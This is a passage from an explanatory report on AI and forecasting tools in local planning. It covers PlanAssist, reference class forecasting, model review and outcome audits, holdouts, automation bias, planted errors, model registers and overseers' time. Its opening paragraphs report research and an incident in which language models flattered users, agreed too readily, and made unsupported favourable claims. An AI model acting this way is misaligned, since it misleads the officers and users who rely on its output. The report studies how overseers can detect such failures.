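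The models in that experiment are now old, but later evidence is similar. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues found that training on human feedback made models more likely to make favourable claims about products without the facts to support them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT because it flattered users and agreed with them too easily. The company thought that a new training signal, based partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, had contributed. Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported the same year that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. Participants rated the flattering replies as better, so a developer who trains on ratings has to counteract this preference.

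None of this research tested planning software. The risk for a tool like PlanAssist would be greatest if its developers counted every accepted draft as a success and trained the model on that. An officer with 40 open cases accepts some drafts because they are right and others because they look finished, and the training would reward both. Corrections from officers who had checked the drawings would be much better training data, but making them takes some of the time the tool is supposed to save.

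### Tools that stop short of a recommendation

A council can use AI without asking it to recommend a decision. Leeds has a tool called Xylo Core that suggests the site history, policies and constraints that seem relevant and supplies a template for the officer's report. According to *Leeds City Council*, a transparency record on the government's website, the tool doesn't recommend whether to approve or refuse an application. Officers could still miss a constraint that it fails to suggest, but they have to work out the conclusion themselves and might notice an inconsistency as they do.

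After fires destroyed thousands of homes in Los Angeles in January 2025, officials began to offer applicants eCheck, a program from the Australian company Archistar that compares building plans with zoning and building rules. Owners and their architects can use it to find and fix faults before they apply. If eCheck wrongly reports a fault, they know the house and have good reason to dispute the report. Public staff still review the plans and can catch faults that eCheck missed, but they may look less carefully at plans that have already passed a check.

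The Planning and Regeneration Committee of the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor, is investigating the use of these tools, according to the London Assembly's *How is AI being used in planning in London?* (2026). In late November the London Assembly's *AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs* (2026) announced that the investigation would continue. Five of the 15 councils in the PlanAssist programme are London boroughs, so the committee is well placed to ask how often their officers change a draft, and what they found when they did.

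## What protects an overseer from a misleading model?

Many safeguards could help an overseer notice that a model is misleading, but few have a track record in real planning decisions. This table groups them by the main problem each one addresses.

| Problem | Safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Weak validation | Reference class forecasting | Field results, for costs |
| Weak validation | Independent model review, outcome audits | In official use, effect on decisions mostly unmeasured |
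| Performativity | Random checks and holdouts | Field use, mostly outside planning |
| Performativity | "Decide and provide" | In official use, effect unmeasured |
| Automation bias | Judging before seeing the advice, other cognitive forcing | Experiments |
| Automation bias | Planted errors | Routine in airport security, untested in planning |
| Automation bias | Monitoring override rates and review times | Easy to do, but weak evidence on its own |
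| All three | Public registers, access for objectors, time and authority to disagree | Individual cases, small studies and proposals |

### The record of similar projects

Reference class forecasting adjusts a project's forecast using the forecast errors of similar past projects. An analyst collects finished projects of the same kind, calculates the percentage by which each departed from its forecast, and applies the typical error to the new project's forecast. The method ignores the new project's details to avoid optimism bias.

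The percentages for British transport schemes come from the Department for Transport's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, which the consultancy Oxford Global Projects prepared in 2020. Costs averaged 30 per cent above the estimate on 355 rail projects worldwide, and passenger numbers averaged 25 per cent below forecast on 132 rail projects.

Suppose a city expects to spend £400 million on a rail line that will bring benefits worth £600 million if the passenger forecast is right. Assume the benefits rise and fall with passenger numbers.

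| Figures used | Cost | Benefits | Benefits per £1 spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The promoter's forecast | £400m | £600m | £1.50 |
| Worldwide record, average | £520m | £450m | £0.87 |
| Worldwide record, median | £476m | £420m | £0.88 |
| British record, average | £556m | £540m | £0.97 |
| British record, median | £448m | £576m | £1.29 |

Judged by the worldwide record, the line costs more than it is worth, but a promoter who insists on British medians can still present it as a good investment. The British record contains only 18 rail projects for costs and 14 for passengers, and the consultants consider fewer than 20 too few. They also recommend averages rather than medians for this kind of calculation, because a few projects go very badly wrong. Both rules count against the promoter's choice of figures, but they protect an overseer only if someone enforces them.

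The same record shows how likely a budget is to be enough. Half of the rail projects overran by 19 per cent or less, and four-fifths by 60 per cent or less. At the final business case, £476 million therefore has an even chance of being enough, and £640 million has a four-in-five chance. At the earliest stage of planning, a four-in-five chance requires £884 million, but an even chance still requires £476 million. Further design work apparently rules out some very large overruns without making the typical estimate more accurate.

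Britain made the method compulsory for large government projects in 2003, and the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* still requires an "outside view" based on similar projects. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared 39 large British transport projects approved after the change with an earlier government study, and found that the average overrun had fallen from 38 to 5 per cent. Officials had set each budget so that the project had an even chance of staying within it, and 62 per cent of the projects did. Among 68 American projects planned without the method, 53 per cent stayed within budget, although their planners had aimed for 70 per cent. The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reports a similar average for British rail, where costs rose by 7 per cent after allowing for uplifts and contingencies.

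This is probably the best field evidence for any safeguard in planning, but it has weaknesses. The 38 per cent comes from 50 large public projects, not only transport schemes, and the later sample leaves out cancelled projects. A bigger budget also reduces overruns even if forecasting has not improved. The British projects still ranged from 58 per cent under budget to 176 per cent over, a wider spread than the American ones. A treasury that pays for dozens of projects benefits considerably from correcting the average, but a city building one tram line still faces most of the uncertainty. Park also notes that the department applied the method only to costs, so the British results are little help in judging whether the method would correct inflated passenger forecasts.

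Two of the method's best-known advocates disagree about whether it works against deliberate slanting. Flyvbjerg thought it had little potential where political or economic pressure was the main cause of error. Kahneman told Park that it should help there too if an independent body carried it out, because the correction comes from past results rather than the promoter's reasoning. But officials still apply the correction to the promoter's estimate, so a promoter who expects them to add 19 per cent can first cut the estimate by 16 per cent and end up at the original figure.

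*Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, reviewed 61 studies and found generally favourable but mixed results, and warnings about this kind of gaming. On one Danish megaproject, the method did not improve cost estimates. In a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, it screened out some bad dams but also some worth building, and did not improve the projects' overall economic performance.

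### Reviewing the model and auditing the outcome

Reference class forecasting corrects a model's output without finding the fault, so somebody also needs to examine the model. The British government wrote rules for this after it cancelled a competition in 2012 to run trains on the West Coast main line because of mistakes in its calculations. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance* (March 2013) led to a manual for government analysts, now in a new edition as the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025).

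The manual divides the work among four roles. A commissioner asks for the analysis and explains what it is for, an analyst carries it out, an assurer checks it, and an approver confirms that the checks were adequate. One person can hold several roles in a small project, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people.

The checks cover both validation and verification, which means checking that the analysis does what its specification requires. For the forecast of 84 cars from 200 homes, verification would include confirming that 0.42 × 200 is 84. Validation would include checking whether the estates that the 0.42 came from resemble the one the developer wants to build. If time runs out before the checks are complete, the analysts should say so in a written statement of the known limitations. That statement would be most useful if it stayed with the forecast all the way to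 the committee.

Nobody seems to have measured what share of errors these reviews catch, but they do miss some. The Department for Education miscalculated school funding for 2024–25 by about £370 million, and its quality assurance did not detect the mistake. The rules require the reviewer to be someone other than the analyst, but on minor work that may be a colleague who shares the analyst's assumptions, which makes the review less independent.

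Rebuilding the model is a more thorough but more expensive check. The National Audit Office's *What makes a super model?* describes how auditors made a full working copy of a department's model, which let them automate their checks and test how much the results moved when the assumptions changed. A small council can't do this for every traffic forecast, but it could have a small team review a sample of its models, as HM Revenue and Customs does. Councillors can also ask useful questions without reading code. The National Audit Office's *Quality assurance of models* (2023) advises audit committees to find out whether an organisation has a suitable system for checking models and uses it.

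An outcome audit compares the forecast with what happened. French law has required one since 1982 for large transport projects with public funding, and the results must be public within five years of opening. The legal requirement matters because an agency that can choose which projects to audit will be tempted to pick its successes. The agency also has to keep the inputs, the range and the model files. If the new estate sends out 110 cars instead of 84, the council needs to know whether the comparison estates were a poor match or the developer never paid for the promised bus.

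Audits come too late to change the decisions they examine, but they supply the record that reference class forecasting needs. They may also make forecasters more accurate, but few agencies have kept good enough records to tell.

### Random checks and holdouts

An audit of a widened road may find that the traffic forecast was accurate, even though it came true only because the widening attracted the traffic. An agency can detect this effect, called performativity, only by finding out what happens where nobody acts on the model.

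Inspectors can partly protect themselves by choosing some cases at random. Suppose a fire department can inspect 1,000 of a city's 10,000 commercial buildings. It inspects the 900 with the highest risk scores and picks the other 100 at random from the remaining 9,100. If ten of those 100 have serious faults, the 9,100 probably contain about 910 such buildings, although the sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from about 450 to 1,600. Inspecting only high-scoring buildings would not have revealed this. If 30 of the next 100 buildings on the list have serious faults, the department finds 20 fewer faulty buildings by sampling at random. The American tax authority makes a similar trade-off when it audits randomly chosen returns, partly to update the formula that selects returns for its ordinary audits.

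A random check shows what the model misses, but to measure the effect of acting on its advice, an agency needs a holdout, a group of areas or cases where officials do not use the model. The closest example among the policing studies is Jabri's, in which officers never saw some of the boxes the program calculated.

Holdouts need many cases to detect an effect. In the earlier example of predicted shop closures, publishing the predictions eventually raised the closure rate on weak streets from 70 to 76.7 per cent. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference, the city would need about 680 weak-street shops with published predictions and another 680 without. It would need more if shops on the same street tend to close or survive together, and it would have to wait five years for the result. Holdouts also raise a moral objection if the model works, because some people go without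 its benefits. Introducing the model area by area, in random order, softens this objection.

### Decide and provide

Cities can't choose at random whether to build a road, so transport planners have developed a different answer to performativity. In their traditional method, "predict and provide", they forecast traffic and build enough road to carry it. In "decide and provide", the council first chooses the outcome it wants, then looks for measures that would achieve it in several possible futures, accepting that its own decision will influence the traffic.

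At the estate of 200 homes, the junction has room for about 100 more cars, and the forecast runs from 60 to 120. Under predict and provide, the council might approve the scheme on the central figure of 84 or demand a bigger junction in case of 120. Under decide and provide, it sets a limit of 100 and asks what would keep traffic below it. If a frequent bus and a safe cycle route cut car trips by a fifth, the three scenarios become 48, 67 and 96 cars, all within the limit. The council could also let the developer build 100 homes first, then count the cars. If the forecast proved too low, the council could require more measures before the rest were built.

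England's national planning policy adopted a "vision-led" version of this approach in December 2024. No published study seems to have tested whether it leads to better decisions than a single forecast. Its obvious weakness is wishful thinking. A developer who promises low car use can avoid paying for road improvements, and if the bus company later withdraws the service that was meant to keep car use low, residents will have neither the bus nor the road improvements. The method therefore depends on binding commitments and traffic counts.

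### Judging before seeing the advice

Someone who follows wrong advice may not have looked at the evidence against it, or may have looked and trusted the machine anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) calls the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. It cites a 1992 experiment in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire. Of the pilots with an automated checklist, 75 per cent followed its instruction to shut down the wrong engine, even though their instruments contradicted it. Only 25 per cent of those with a traditional checklist shut down the wrong engine.

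Cognitive forcing means designing software so that people have to think before accepting its advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions on 199 people choosing ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some participants had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for its suggestion and some saw it only if they asked. Compared with simply showing the AI's advice and explanation, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

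A later test with professionals was less encouraging. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional judgment before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Writing down a view may make people defend it, which does harm if the AI is usually right.

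The main drawback for planning officers would be the extra time. The time savings reported for PlanAssist depend on officers starting from its draft, and an officer who wrote a full assessment first would lose most of them. A council could instead require officers to write their own assessment first for one application in ten, chosen at random. This would reduce a 58 per cent time saving to about 52 per cent and give the council a regular sample of independent judgments to compare with the tool's.

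Cognitive forcing seems better suited to weak automation bias, because it makes people look at the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues propose countering strong automation bias with software that questions users about their reasons or presents reasons to doubt the recommendation. They argue for these tools on philosophical grounds but did not test them.

### Override rates and planted errors

A council can easily count how often officers override a tool's recommendation, but a low rate alone proves nothing. In an invented example, two councils have the same rate.

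| | Council A | Council B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations that officers correct | 20 | 10 |
| Sound recommendations that officers overturn | 0 | 10 |
| Override rate | 2 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Wrong decisions after review | 0 | 100 |

Council A has a good tool and excellent officers, while Council B's review has achieved nothing. A high override rate is just as ambiguous. In *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues studied inspectors who often overrode an algorithm's recommendations without getting better results. Changes in the rate can still be a useful warning. If overrides fall from 8 per cent to 1 per cent in a year, either the tool has improved or officers have stopped checking, and a manager should find out which.

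Review times expose extreme cases, but an officer can leave a file open without reading it, and will have a reason to do so once managers set a minimum time.

Planting errors measures checking more directly than the override rate, which can't be used to estimate how many errors go unnoticed. Suppose a council slips 50 faulty drafts into officers' work over a year and the officers catch 35, or 70 per cent. In the same year they find 14 real errors. If the real errors are as hard to spot as the planted ones, there were about 20, and the officers missed about six.

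Airport security routinely uses this method. Software adds an image of a weapon to an X-ray of real luggage, then tells the screener that the weapon wasn't real. Planting errors may also keep people alert by making errors less rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in 100 did.

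The estimate is too optimistic if the planted errors are easy to spot, like the mistyped digits in the experiment on emissions figures. A planning test should therefore include drafts that omit a tree order or misapply a policy. It should use copies of old applications, or a system that withdraws every planted error before the council issues a decision. Britain's energy department already trains people to check models by giving them a sabotaged one, according to the Government Analysis Function.

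### Registers and access for objectors

People outside a public body can't challenge a model they don't know exists. The UK government's *Addendum to the Aqua Book* (2023) says departments should publish a list of their business-critical models at least once a year, meaning models that influence major spending or could do serious damage if they were wrong. A year earlier, the National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) had found 962 of these models on departments' internal lists, but only nine of 17 departments had published a register. In a sample of 75 models, 45 had no public information about them.

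Even a complete register is only a starting point. The business department's list, BEIS (2022), names the main models behind its policies, but an objector can't learn from the names whether a model was accurate or how it affected a particular decision. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), the American federal inventory is larger, with 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo proposes that agencies also keep a file on each AI system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Under these proposals, agencies would have to follow a new official procedure for any update that in effect changed a rule, and courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. The proposals are for American law, and nobody has tried them as a package.

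Dutch judges have required more than a register. In May 2017 the Raad van State ruled that the government had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the AERIUS program fully, promptly and without being asked. Otherwise people who wanted to challenge a permit could not tell how the program had reached its result.

A neighbour who objects to an extension needs much less than this, mainly the facts the tool used about the two houses. For larger schemes, a council could pay for one independent expert to answer objectors' questions. Suppliers may object that this would reveal commercial secrets, so councils should settle the disclosure terms before buying the software.

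### Time and authority to disagree

These checks fail if the people responsible for them have no time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier concentrating on borderline answers or the AI's weak points. Planning officers could similarly spend less time on ordinary loft conversions and more on listed buildings, but only if somebody has measured where the tool goes wrong.

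Overseers also need the power to act on what they find, and how much depends on the kind of error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who check single outputs from people who monitor a system's overall results. An officer can correct one wrongly measured extension, but someone who monitors results from many councils needs the authority to suspend the tool or have it changed. The framework is based on research in several fields, but Gaube and colleagues have not tested it in a working office.

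People who disagree with a forecast can't always get their view to the people who decide, as happened with Enfield's ecologist and the Clem7 forecasters. A council could require officers' reports to include any specialist's unresolved objection in the specialist's own words, and require consultants to send their full range of forecasts directly to the planning officer. These requirements would add a page or two to some reports. They would not help when the specialist has missed the problem too, or when an employer discourages staff from putting doubts in writing.
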